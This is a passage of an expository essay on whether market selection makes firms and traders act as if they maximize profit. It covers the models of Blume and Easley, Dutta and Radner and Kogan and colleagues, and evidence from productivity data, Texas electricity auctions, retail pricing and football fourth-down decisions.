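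A badly run firm can stay open as long as mistaken investors have money. In one example, a wasteful third firm makes only 80 percent as much as the wheel firm from the same inputs. A mistaken investor always puts 87.5 percent of his savings into the frame firm and the rest into the wasteful one. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. He ends up with all the wealth only if he begins with more than about 99.94 percent of it. Otherwise his share ends up fluctuating between about 38 and 71 percent, and the wasteful firm never closes. The second investor tends to put too little into the frame firm, which raises its return, and the mistaken investor profits because he happens to have put most of his money there.

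The example shows that failure is possible but not that it is common. At the prices he expects, the second investor is indifferent between the frame firm and the wheel firm, so Blume and Easley had to choose a rule for how he divides his money. They say that other rules can lead him to take over from any starting point. In their examples, where everyone saves the same share of wealth, an investor whose forecasts were correct no matter what the others did would also take over. But they object that assuming such an investor doesn't explain where he would come from, since he would have to anticipate every mistake the others make. Friedman's claim about firms therefore depends on whether markets shift wealth toward investors with accurate beliefs.

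### Maximizers that go bankrupt

Blume and Easley's model leaves out luck. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, put it back in and reached the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model, a firm that maximizes profits eventually goes bankrupt with probability one, while firms with other goals may last forever.

In the model, a firm's earnings are random each period, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. The manager decides how much to pay out and how much risk to take. Profit is defined as the expected value of all future payouts to the owners and investors, with later payouts discounted. The definition uses payouts rather than earnings because a firm that maximized the value of its earnings would never pay its owners or investors, since keeping the cash helps the firm survive longer.

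A dollar kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but the owners don't receive that dollar now. As the firm's capital grows, each additional dollar adds less to its safety and earns less when invested. Above some level of capital, which Dutta and Radner call b*, a dollar is worth more to the owners paid out than kept in the firm. A maximizer therefore pays out nothing until its capital reaches b*, then pays out any excess. Since its capital never exceeds b*, a long enough run of losses can always use it up. If the chance of such a run were 2 percent a year, the firm would have a 13 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 2 percent chance of lasting two.

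A more cautious firm could pay out a fixed amount w each year, less than its average earnings m. Its capital then tends to grow, and with it the firm's protection. The probability that it never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s),

where y is its starting capital and s is the variance of its yearly earnings. Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, the firm starts with 50 and earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so that s is 100. If it pays out 8 a year, it has an 86 percent chance of surviving forever. If it pays out 9, the chance falls to 63 percent, and if it pays out all 10, to zero.

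Investors will fund a cautious firm if it pays them the market return, and the best firms can usually earn more than that. The manager of such a firm can pay investors their return and leave his own share of the profits in the business. Dutta and Radner show that this is enough to give the firm a chance of lasting forever. If new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the surviving cautious firms accumulate while the maximizers eventually fail, and the maximizers' share of all firms falls toward zero.

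A defender of the as-if assumption can reply that non-maximizers might take a long time to displace maximizers. Suppose that every year nine maximizers start up, along with one non-maximizer that never fails, and that the maximizers last 50 years on average. After a century, about 80 percent of firms are still maximizers. The share falls to 31 percent after a thousand years and 4 percent after ten thousand, but few industries stay the same for that long.

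Dutta and Radner consider several other replies. A firm in trouble might raise new money, but if this becomes more expensive each time, the owners will eventually prefer to close it. Outsiders might take over a firm that hoards cash, which could limit the hoarding without ending it. The selection argument holds in full if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because no investor would then accept less than the maximum. If copying takes any time, some firms that don't maximize will get funding.

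The best reply is that whether a model of maximizers works depends on what the economist wants to predict. *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson 1994) had extended Winter's critique by arguing that the meaning of maximizing behavior is not straightforward in an evolutionary setting. Dutta and Radner's firms illustrate this. The cautious manager who leaves his share in the business can otherwise run it exactly as a maximizer would until the date when the maximizer would have failed. Up to that date, the two firms make the same goods at the same cost and differ only in what they pay out. A model of maximizers could therefore predict the cautious manager's output correctly but get his firm's cash reserves and lifespan wrong.

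### Selection by relative profit

In the cases discussed so far, whether a firm prospers or fails depends on its absolute profit. Alchian, however, had said that a firm has to beat its actual competitors. The economist Mark Schaffer showed in 1989 that when firms are few enough to affect each other's profits, selection on relative profit can favor a firm that doesn't maximize its own profit, because it can get ahead by reducing its rivals' profits more than its own.

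Take a market with two firms, where the price is 100 minus their total output and each unit costs 10 to make.

| Output of A | Output of B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 675 | 450 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 45 | 25 | 450 | 675 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | −250 | −225 |

If firms A and B both maximize profits, each produces 30, since neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If A raises its output to 45, it loses a quarter of its profit, but B loses half. If investors or customers favor the more profitable firm, A grows at B's expense. If B instead copies A, both produce 45 and neither makes any profit.

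The difference between the two firms' profits equals the price minus 10, multiplied by the difference in their outputs. The firm that produces more therefore earns more when the price is above cost and loses more when it is below. If both firms produce 45 and one switches to another amount q, that firm earns (45 − q)² less than the other. The last two rows of the table show this for 30 and 50. The firm that cuts back to 30 raises its own profit from 0 to 450 but still earns less than the other firm.

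Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that this holds for any number of identical firms selling the same good. In his model, firms copy whichever output earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally one tries an output at random. When these experiments are rare, the market spends almost all its time at the output where price equals marginal cost. In the two-firm example, one experiment can move the firms from 30 to 45, but moving them back takes more than one.

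This damages the survivor claim, because the surviving firms don't maximize profits, and both lose money if they also have to pay rent. But the outcome is exactly the competitive equilibrium, with 90 units sold at a price of 10. An economist would predict it correctly by assuming that firms maximize profits and take the price as given, but would predict 60 units at a price of 40 under the more realistic assumption that two maximizers account for their effect on the price. So a defender can keep the aggregate claim for only one of the two maximizing models, and must know how firms are selected to tell which one.

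The prices in the two models also get closer as the number of firms grows. With n maximizers that take account of their effect on the price, the price is 10 + 90/(n + 1), which is 40 with two firms, 19 with nine and 11 with 89. In a large industry, the price is therefore almost the same whether success depends on absolute or relative profit.

With only two firms, the outcome depends on what their owners compare their profits with. Suppose A's owner tries 45 for a month. If he compares his profit with the previous month's, he sees he is 225 worse off and goes back to 30. If he compares it with B's, he sees he is 225 ahead.

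## How strongly real markets weed out badly run firms

If competition quickly removed badly run firms, the survivors in an industry would be about equally efficient. Economists can check this with records of what individual factories buy and sell. For a few decisions, such as how to bid in an electricity auction, they can also calculate the most profitable choice and compare it with what each firm did.

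### Productivity gaps among survivors

Total factor productivity is a plant's output divided by a weighted combination of its inputs, such as labor, equipment and materials. Syverson's 2010 research review, *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, such as saw blades, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. Syverson also cites ratios above 5 for China and India. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish industries.

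These gaps probably overstate the differences in how well managers run their plants. Suppose two plants each spend $100 on inputs, and the weaker one breaks even with $100 in sales. With a ratio of 1.92, the stronger plant has $192 in sales and keeps 48 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, a margin few manufacturers earn. Some of the gap must come from bad years and from differences the data don't include, such as more skilled workers who cost more per hour. Syverson warns that productivity is a residual, so any output that comes from unmeasured differences in inputs counts as productivity.

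The gaps also last. A plant keeps roughly 60 to 80 percent of its lead over the industry average from one year to the next, so between 8 and 33 percent of the lead would remain after five years. The true yearly rates are probably somewhat higher, because errors in the data make leads seem to fade faster than they do. Five years is a long time for a mistake to last if competition is supposed to correct it, but a short time for selection to work. In the earlier example, well-run firms that grew ten percentage points faster than the rest still needed 50 years to hold half of an industry's capital.

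Syverson reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied, and that the shift of business toward them contributes substantially to productivity growth. Alchian expected this kind of selection. Enke predicted that only firms close to the best policy would remain, which fits the data much less well.

### Efficient plants and profitable plants

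Most of these studies measure output by revenue, because few records include prices. A plant can therefore look productive just because it charges more. For example, two brickworks might each spend $960 a day on the same inputs. The first makes 1,100 bricks and sells them at 90 cents, for $990. The second makes 1,000 but has no competitor nearby, so it charges $1.05 and takes in $1,050. If the inputs then cost $40 more a day, the first brickworks loses $10 a day and the second still earns $50. The first closes even though it is more efficient, and a researcher who saw only revenue would conclude that the less productive plant had failed.

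In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Plants that produced more per unit of input tended to charge less, while plants with more revenue per unit of input tended to charge more. Both efficiency and demand affected survival, and earlier studies had understated each effect by mixing the two.

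This supports Friedman's premise that profit determines which firms last, but a plant's survival doesn't show that its costs are low. Separating prices from quantities also makes competition look stronger in one respect. Foster and colleagues found that young producers charge less than established ones, so revenue-based figures had understated how efficient new plants are and how much they add to an industry's productivity.

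### Improvements that Indian textile firms had not made

A less productive firm may have older machines or a worse location, so a productivity gap doesn't show that the firm could have done better, but an experiment can. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with a control group. The trial covered 17 firms between 2008 and 2011, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research nonprofit IPA.

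Productivity in the plants that received help rose by 17 percent in the first year. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial, quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by about $325,000. Firms that received only a diagnosis of their problems typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates, which the added profit would have covered in about nine months.

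Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had passed up these gains mainly because they lacked information. In a policy brief also titled *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom (2011) explained why competition had not corrected the problem. India charged a 50 percent tariff on competing Chinese imports and restricted foreign ownership, so badly run firms could stay open. Well-run firms had trouble expanding because the courts were too overloaded to prosecute fraud effectively. Owners hesitated to give much authority to managers from outside the family, so the number of family members limited how far a firm could grow. Winter's condition that firms with higher earnings grow faster therefore held only weakly.

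The trial covered 17 firms in a protected industry, so we cannot use it to estimate how much American or German factories would gain from similar advice. But it shows that large firms can survive for years without making changes that would quickly pay for themselves.

### Bids in the Texas electricity market

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, could calculate how much profit a firm gave up through its bids. Generators in Texas sold most of their electricity under contracts, but 2 to 5 percent went through an auction that balanced supply and demand at the last minute. For each hour, a firm listed how much it would raise or lower its output at various prices. Hortaçsu and Puller estimated each firm's costs from its plants' fuel efficiency and the price of fuel. They used these costs and the rivals' bids to work out the most profitable bid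 for 35 firms on weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003.

A firm scores 0 percent if it stays out of the auction and 100 percent if it makes the best possible bid.

| Firm | Largest possible gain per hour | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| Guadalupe | $2,380 | 6% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% |
| Denton | $31 | 35% |

Twenty-two of the 35 firms achieved less than 20 percent, and two of those would have done better by staying out. Their usual mistake was to ask too high a price. In one auction, Guadalupe could have produced more electricity at a cost of $28 per megawatt-hour but offered no more until the price reached $33.

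The best possible bid depended on what rivals did that day, which no trader knew in advance. But the grid operator published total bids after two days, so Hortaçsu and Puller also tested a simple rule of choosing the best response to rivals' bids from three days earlier. This rule would have earned the average firm $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 with perfect hindsight. Every firm except Reliant would have earned much more with the rule than it actually did.

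The mistakes also affected the market as a whole. Meeting the balancing demand cost 27 percent more than it would have if every firm had bid its true cost. A model of profit-maximizing firms explains part of this waste, because large firms can profit by holding back output to raise the price. But when Hortaçsu and Puller replaced the bids of the six most successful firms, including the three largest, with bids at cost, 81 percent of the waste remained. It came from the other firms, which the model predicts would bid close to cost. Most of them erred in the same direction, so their mistakes did not cancel out. Because of missing data, this calculation covers only 62 of 220 periods, mostly from the market's first six months.

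Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, modeled less than ideal bidders. A firm at the lowest level covers its contracts and otherwise ignores the auction. A firm at the next level responds optimally to rivals it assumes are all at the lowest level, and a firm at each higher level assumes its rivals are spread over the levels below. In 99 auctions from the market's second year, the smallest of the 12 firms in the model had about a 50 percent chance of being at the lowest level. Only the largest firms behaved much like ideal bidders. During a two-month outage at a nuclear plant, this model predicted the firms' profits better than one in which every firm responded optimally to its rivals.

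### Store prices and fourth downs

Retail chains seem to set about the right prices on average, but don't vary them enough between stores. If a jar of sauce costs a chain $2, Robinson's formula gives a best price of $4 in a store where the price elasticity of demand is 2, and $3 in a store where customers are more price-sensitive and the elasticity is 3. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price in both kinds of store, and estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million in profit a year as a result. Differences in average prices between chains, however, were broadly consistent with profit maximization. An economist could therefore use the ideal model to predict which chain will be more expensive, but would wrongly predict how a chain will change its prices in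 one city after a large local employer closes.

Professional American football is another place to look for maximizing behavior, because competition is intense and winning is valuable. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can try for the remaining yards, giving up the ball on the spot if it falls short, or it can kick, either for three points or to push the opponent back. Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, estimated the average value of each choice from records of National Football League games. He used dynamic programming, which values a position by what is likely to follow from it.

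For example, a team two yards from the goal line can kick for an almost certain 3 points. If it tries for a touchdown, usually worth 7, and succeeds three times in seven, it also averages 3 points. But the failed attempts leave the opponent two yards from its own goal line, a much worse position than after a successful kick, so trying for the touchdown is better. The newspaper column *Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view* quotes Romer's conclusion that a team at midfield should try for a first down rather than kick if it needs five yards or less. Early in the game, teams almost always kicked.

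Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so Romer estimated their chances of success from third-down plays. Critics object that defenses may play differently on fourth down, and that the few teams that do try may be unusually likely to succeed. These objections matter most for close decisions, but Romer found large, systematic departures from the best choice. Coaches could have read his argument, since ESPN noted in 2006 that the paper had already been online for more than four years. *What was lost?*, a later study of the same decision, reported no known evidence that coaches had changed their behavior in response.

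### Costs that a researcher cannot see

A defender of profit maximization can reply that these firms were avoiding costs the researcher left out. One participant in the Texas market estimated that even a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. At $31 an hour, Denton could have gained at most about $270,000 a year from perfect bidding, so it was right not to set up a trading operation. This defense is much weaker for Guadalupe, which gave up about $5 million a year even if other hours offered only a quarter as much as the evening hour in the table.

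Hortaçsu and Puller nevertheless thought that the cost of trading explained most of the pattern. Hortaçsu and colleagues later estimated that optimal bidding would gain firms between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year each, which seemed enough to pay for a trading operation. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that every hour of the year is as profitable as the evening peak. But the study also tested whether difficulty in changing output or a secret agreement to raise prices could explain the pattern. Firms had software that changed their plants' output automatically, and small firms' plants could change output at least as quickly as large firms' plants. A secret agreement would have required the large firms to pay many small ones to stay out of the auction.

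The reply works only if someone can measure the missing cost separately. Otherwise a defender can explain any apparent mistake by assuming a cost just large enough to justify it, and the claim that firms maximize profits no longer predicts anything. Traders could put a number on the cost of a trading operation. It is harder to estimate how much a retail chain would lose if customers resented paying more than people in the next town. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also discuss managerial inertia, but inertia is a reason firms fail to maximize profits, not a cost that would make uniform prices optimal.

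In football, the drawback of gambling that the analysis leaves out may fall on the coach instead of the team. Fans and owners may blame him for a failed gamble but forgive a conventional kick, as Alchian's account of imitation would suggest. Kicking may then be rational for the coach, even though the team wins fewer games than it could. This explanation defends the coach's rationality but gives up the claim that the team, which is the firm in this case, maximizes.

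### What brings firms closer to the best choice

Firms tend to bid better when they have more to gain. Hortaçsu and Puller found that, among the Texas firms that did their own bidding, each additional 100 megawatts a firm could profitably trade was associated with capturing about 9 percentage points more of the possible profit. Larger firms can spread the cost of good traders over more sales. But stakes do not explain why TXU captured a smaller share than the City of Bryan, even though TXU could have gained more than six times as much per hour. In the 2019 study, managers' education also mattered, though less than firm size.

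Repetition helped little, even though the auctions ran every hour. The 2008 study found an improvement of only about 3 percentage points per 100 days, and the 2019 study found that firms offered about the same amount of capacity in the second year as in the first. Several bidders said they didn't have the resources to check afterward how well they had done. A firm sees only what its bid earned and has to calculate what a different bid would have earned. A football coach gets even less useful feedback, because a good gamble can easily fail and he may not face a similar one for weeks.

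Strong competition doesn't necessarily correct a particular bad decision, because it acts on a firm's total profit. A Texas generator could waste most of its opportunities in the balancing auction and still do well from its contracts. By Hortaçsu and Puller's rough calculation, firms that made the most of their contracts would have averaged 80 percent of the best possible result overall. Only one of the firms in the 2019 study had changed hands by 2005. In football, a team that kicks too often is at little disadvantage against rivals that do the same, so the mistake can persist despite intense competition until some team stops making it. Where firms differ more, competition can favor the better ones. Hortaçsu and colleagues describe a study by Goldfarb and Xiao (2011), which found that strategically sophisticated firms were more likely to survive after American local telephone markets opened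 to competition.

Firms also need time to adjust. Football coaches have become noticeably more willing to go for it on fourth down since the late 2010s, more than a decade after Romer's paper. Electricity companies in Britain adjusted faster. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite research showing that a model of ideal bidders could explain the companies' bids three to four years after deregulation. They caution that such a model does not apply to auctions that happen rarely, or that take place soon after deregulation or a major shock.

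## How markets shift wealth toward traders with accurate beliefs

Friedman's argument about firms depends on the market selection hypothesis, the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with accurate beliefs, so that prices come to reflect those beliefs. Blume and Easley quote an early version from the economist Paul Cootner, who wrote in 1964 that any group of traders who consistently forecast stock prices better than average would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts more and more weight.

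*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) distinguishes selection from two other ways prices could become accurate: balancing, in which opposite errors cancel out in the price, and learning, in which traders infer from the price what others know. Only selection works even when traders never change their minds and their errors all run in the same direction.

### A bet on a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Before each toss, traders can buy tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails. This market is complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible outcome. Anna believes the probability of heads is 0.6, and Ben believes it is 0.5. Each has $100 to bet and logarithmic utility, which means a one percent gain in wealth is worth as much to them when they are rich as when they are poor. Traders like this divide their money in proportion to their beliefs,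 whatever the tickets cost, so Anna puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, while Ben puts $50 on each.

Together they spend $110 on heads and $90 on tails. The winning tickets have to pay out the whole $200, so a heads ticket costs 55 cents and a tails ticket 45 cents. The price of heads is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the coin lands heads, Anna has $109.09 and Ben has $90.91. If it lands tails, Anna has $88.89 and Ben has $111.11.

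Heads therefore multiplies the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After any outcome,

new wealth ratio = old wealth ratio × (probability Anna gave the outcome / probability Ben gave it).

The ticket price cancels because both traders paid it. Their spending between tosses also cancels, as long as both spend the same share of their wealth.

The traders' shares of the wealth change according to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Suppose an onlooker starts out thinking that Anna and Ben are equally likely to be right about the coin. After one head, Bayes' rule gives Anna a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.25), or 54.5 percent. She then holds $109.09 of the $200, which is also 54.5 percent. The next heads ticket costs 55.5 cents, which matches the probability the onlooker would give to another head. Blume and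 Easley show that the match holds for any number of traders and tosses. The price becomes more accurate, as if someone were learning from the coin, although neither trader has learned anything.

The speed of selection depends on the average change in the logarithm of the wealth ratio, which is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020 per toss. Over 100 tosses this adds up to about 2.01, so the typical ratio is e^2.01, or about 7.5. Luck can easily outweigh this advantage at first.

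| Tosses | Typical ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's | Chance that Ben is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 37% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 18% |
| 500 | 24,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 560 million | less than 0.1% |

Anna is certain to win in the long run, but that may take a very long time. A football bettor might place 1,000 bets in a few seasons, while someone betting on American presidential elections will see about 15 in an adult lifetime. Small errors also cost much less than large ones. If Ben believed 0.58 instead of 0.5, his error would be a fifth as large, but Anna would need about 2,400 tosses to build the lead she typically gets in 100 when he believes 0.5. Even against a Ben who believes 0.5, she would typically need about 230 tosses to catch up if she started with only 1 percent of the wealth.

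### When accuracy decides who survives

Anna wins because she bets well, which takes more than knowing the odds. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that, among traders who save at the same rate, one who has correct beliefs and bets in proportion to them ends up with all the wealth. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule, and it maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth. If nobody follows it, a trader with worse beliefs can win. For example, suppose Anna is too cautious to put more than 52 percent of her money on heads, while Ben believes the probability of heads is 0.58 and puts 58 percent on it. Ben then ends up with all the wealth despite his less accurate beliefs, because only the bets affect how much each trader wins.

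Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, modeled traders who choose how much to save as well as what to buy. He found that, among traders who discount the future equally, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy in which no one can gain without someone else losing, a condition that trade in complete markets satisfies. If such an economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, survival depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on attitudes to risk.

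Caution doesn't protect a trader with inaccurate beliefs, because traders with different fixed beliefs disagree completely about the distant future. Ben is sure that half of all tosses will eventually be heads, and Anna is sure that six in ten will be. Ben thinks a future where six in ten are heads is impossible, so he is willing to sell everything he would own in it, and however cautious he is, he sees no risk in the sale. He ends up with nothing because six in ten tosses do turn out to be heads.

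The theorems also cover traders who revise their beliefs. Traders who use Bayes' rule, and who did not rule out the truth at the start, outlast comparable traders who don't use it. Blume and Easley found that among such learners, those who began with fewer unknowns outlast the others. Suppose Anna knows only that the coin has some fixed probability of heads, while Clara also allows for the possibility that each toss depends on the one before. Both will come to believe that the probability of heads is 0.6, but Clara takes longer, so Anna ends up with all the wealth even though Clara's beliefs also become correct.

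### Patience and missing markets

For repeated independent events such as coin tosses, Blume and Easley calculate a survival index for each trader:

ln β − Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)).

Here β is the trader's discount factor, p(s) is the true probability of outcome s, and q(s) is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum, called relative entropy, measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. It is 0 for Anna and 0.020 for Ben. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

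Patience can therefore make up for inaccurate beliefs. If Anna's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Ben saves more of his wealth and eventually holds almost all the wealth in the market, so the price of a heads ticket converges to 50 cents. Patience matters less where people bet often, because impatience lowers a trader's relative wealth at a fixed yearly rate, while accuracy raises it with every bet. If those discount factors were yearly and the coin were tossed every day, Anna's accuracy would add more than 7 a year to the logarithm of the ratio of her wealth to Ben's, and her impatience would subtract only 0.03.

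Missing markets are a more serious problem, since no real market lets people bet on everything. Traders might be able to bet on whether it rains, for instance, but not on whether the rain will be a shower or a flood. Two people who agree about the chance of rain but disagree about floods will then make the same bets, so the one who is right about floods can't win money from the other.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove that any trader who survives in an incomplete market could have survived with some mistaken belief that led to exactly the same trades. Such a mistake doesn't affect prices because it doesn't change what anyone does. They also construct markets in which a trader survives although she is wrong and less patient than an accurate rival, and in which prices would change if she corrected her beliefs. They prove that such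 cases exist in a wide range of incomplete markets, but they don't show how much mistaken survivors distort prices in practice.

Mistakes can help a trader survive. In an example from Blume and Easley, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. The higher price leads accurate traders to spend more now and save less, while the optimists save too much and end up with the wealth. The accurate traders choose what is best for them at every step, but those choices don't maximize their chance of surviving. Sandroni noted that accurate traders with logarithmic utility have an advantage even in incomplete markets, so the result depends on how accurate traders save and invest as well as on which markets are missing.

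### Noise traders and the reward for taking risks

Noise traders are people who trade on worthless information as if it gave them an edge. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that noise traders can earn more on average than well-informed investors. In the paper's model, two assets pay the same certain dividend, say $5 a year. One might be a bond that always costs $100. The other is in fixed supply, and its price rises and falls with the noise traders' mood.

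The second asset is risky only because noise traders move its price unpredictably. An informed investor who has to sell next year can't be sure what it will fetch, so he buys it only at a discount. If it sells for $90 on average, it yields 5.6 percent a year, compared with 5 percent on the bond. Noise traders who are usually too optimistic hold more of it and collect more of the extra return. But they also buy most heavily when they have pushed the price up, which lowers their returns, so they earn more than informed investors only if their optimism is moderate and informed investors dislike the risk enough.

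However, Blume and Easley point out that a higher average return is not enough for survival. If a bookmaker offers even odds on the coin, a gambler who stakes half his wealth on heads every time gains 10 percent per toss on average, while one who stakes a fifth gains only 4 percent. But after 60 heads and 40 tails, the first gambler has lost 97 percent of his money and the second has 7.5 times what she started with. The first gambler's higher average comes from a few extremely lucky runs.

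De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, therefore looked at wealth itself. They modeled noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary but have no effect on prices. They found that such traders can come to hold a large share of total wealth with probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and spend more. This can happen because an accurate investor may be more cautious than is best for growth. At the bookmaker's even odds, an accurate bettor who stakes 5 percent of her wealth typically grows richer by 0.9 percent per toss, while an overconfident bettor who stakes 15 percent typically grows richer by 1.9 percent.

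The weak point of this argument is that the bookmaker's odds never change. If overconfident traders came to own most of a real market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and accurate traders might profit by betting against them. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) lets prices respond. A 2004 draft by Kogan and colleagues describes a growing economy with two equally risk-averse traders, one accurate and one mistaken, who consume only at the end. If both have logarithmic utility, the accurate trader always wins. But if both are more risk-averse than that, a moderate optimist wins, while pessimists and more extreme optimists disappear. For example, if dividends really grow by 5 percent per period with a standard deviation of 15 percent, and both traders have a relative risk aversion of 2 (a logarithmic trader's is 1), a trader who expects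 growth anywhere between 5 and 9.5 percent will outlast the one who knows the truth.

The 2004 example does not contradict the theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley, which assume that total resources are bounded and that people consume along the way. Kogan and colleagues later allowed for such consumption and found that the market selection hypothesis holds if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that it can't be extended much further. A defender of the hypothesis can reasonably say that these conditions cover many of the models economists use. The 2004 example still matters for investors saving toward a distant date.

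### Moving prices with very little money

Friedman assumed that traders who lose their money stop affecting prices. Kogan and colleagues give a simple counterexample. An economy has a single stock, which will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, with high dividends more likely than low ones. Measured against a bond that always pays 1, the stock is worth 0.50. Its price falls to 0.25 when the economy also includes a trader who buys 99 percent of everything there will be to consume if the dividend is below 0.01, and a tiny fixed amount otherwise. The chance of such a low dividend is 1 in 10,000, and the trader needs only about 3 percent of total wealth to make these purchases.

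People will pay a great deal for anything that pays off in a disaster, because they would otherwise have almost nothing. The trader claims most of what is left in that case, so everyone else will pay even more for a share of it. The bond pays in full in a disaster and the stock pays next to nothing, so the stock loses half its value relative to the bond.

A trader who is merely pessimistic can have a similar effect. In one of the draft's 400-period simulations, a trader with logarithmic utility expects dividends to grow by 0.5 percent per period when they really grow by 5 percent. By period 150 he has almost certainly lost nearly all his wealth, but over a wide range of outcomes the stock's expected return per unit of risk is about three times what it would be without him, because he is still betting on disasters.

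These effects are strongest when there may be almost nothing left to consume, which the theorems with bounded resources rule out. But they mean that an economist can't conclude that prices are accurate just because accurate traders hold most of the money. The survival of mistaken traders doesn't prove that prices are wrong either, since Kogan and colleagues report that such traders may survive without affecting prices at all.

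### The best forecaster and the average of the crowd

Even when selection works perfectly, the price ends up only as accurate as the best trader's belief. Suppose Carl, who believes the probability of heads is 0.65, replaces Anna in the coin market. If he and Ben start with equal wealth, a heads ticket costs 57.5 cents, 2.5 cents below its true value of 60. Carl's belief is more accurate than Ben's, so he gradually wins Ben's money. The price rises until it settles at 65 cents, twice as far from the true value as it was at the start.

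Which trader survives can depend on who else is in the market. Muraviev (2012) found in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* that a trader who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much.

The price doesn't settle at the average belief when two traders are equally accurate, either. If Carl believed 0.695, he would be almost exactly as wrong as Ben, measured by relative entropy, and neither trader's share of the wealth would shrink to zero for good. But Blume and Easley show that in such a case each trader repeatedly comes to hold nearly all the wealth, so the price keeps swinging between their beliefs.

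Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, argue that when a market selects the most accurate trader, it loses the accuracy it could have gained by balancing opposite biases. They also found that the market can keep this accuracy if traders give some weight to the market's own forecast. Suppose Ben still privately believes 0.5 and Carl 0.65, but each bets on a mixture of 80 percent the current price and 20 percent his private view. When Carl has nearly all the wealth, the price is near 0.65 and Ben bets as if the probability were 0.62. That is closer to the true 0.6 than Carl's 0.65, so Ben starts to win his money back. When Ben has nearly all the wealth, the price is near 0.5, and Carl gains by betting as if the probability were 0.53. Neither can eliminate the other, and on average the price stays closer to 0.6 than either private view.

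The more weight such traders give to the price, the more accurate it becomes, although if they all relied on it entirely, nothing would determine it. For the price to become more accurate, their private errors also have to lie on opposite sides of the truth. If Ben's estimate were 0.7, no mixture of his view and Carl's could bring the price below 0.65. Traders who share a mistake, as AI systems built on the same model might, would not correct it by listening to one another.

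### A model in which careless traders persist

Different types of trader can also survive selection together if each benefits from the other. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, divides traders into a disciplined type and a type that relies on emotion and rules of thumb, and whichever type earns more grows. Disciplined traders profit from the other type's mispricing, so they do best when they are rare. The other type does better when disciplined traders are common, because disciplined traders provide liquidity (people ready to trade) and keep prices sensible.

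In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined trading costs more than careless trading, and the market settles with 37.5 percent of traders disciplined, whatever the initial share. If algorithms and AI removed the extra cost, the share would rise to 62.5 percent. Careless traders would disappear only if disciplined trading became much cheaper than careless trading. If the two types instead harm each other, their initial shares determine which one takes over.

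The model contains no prices or data, so its conclusion depends on the assumption that careless traders gain enough from the presence of disciplined ones. In the coin market, by contrast, Anna's growth rate exceeds Ben's by the same 2 percent per toss whether Ben holds most of the wealth or almost none of it, so his share keeps shrinking, however small it gets.

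## Budget constraints and market rules that make random traders efficient

A budget limits traders immediately, while market selection is slow because traders have to win or lose a lot of money before prices change much. A shopper with $100 can't spend $150, whether or not she thinks about what she buys. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that budgets alone can make people who choose at random buy less of a good when its price rises. Thirty years later, two other economists found that programs bidding at random could produce an almost perfectly efficient market, as long as none of them traded at a loss.

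### Shoppers who choose at random

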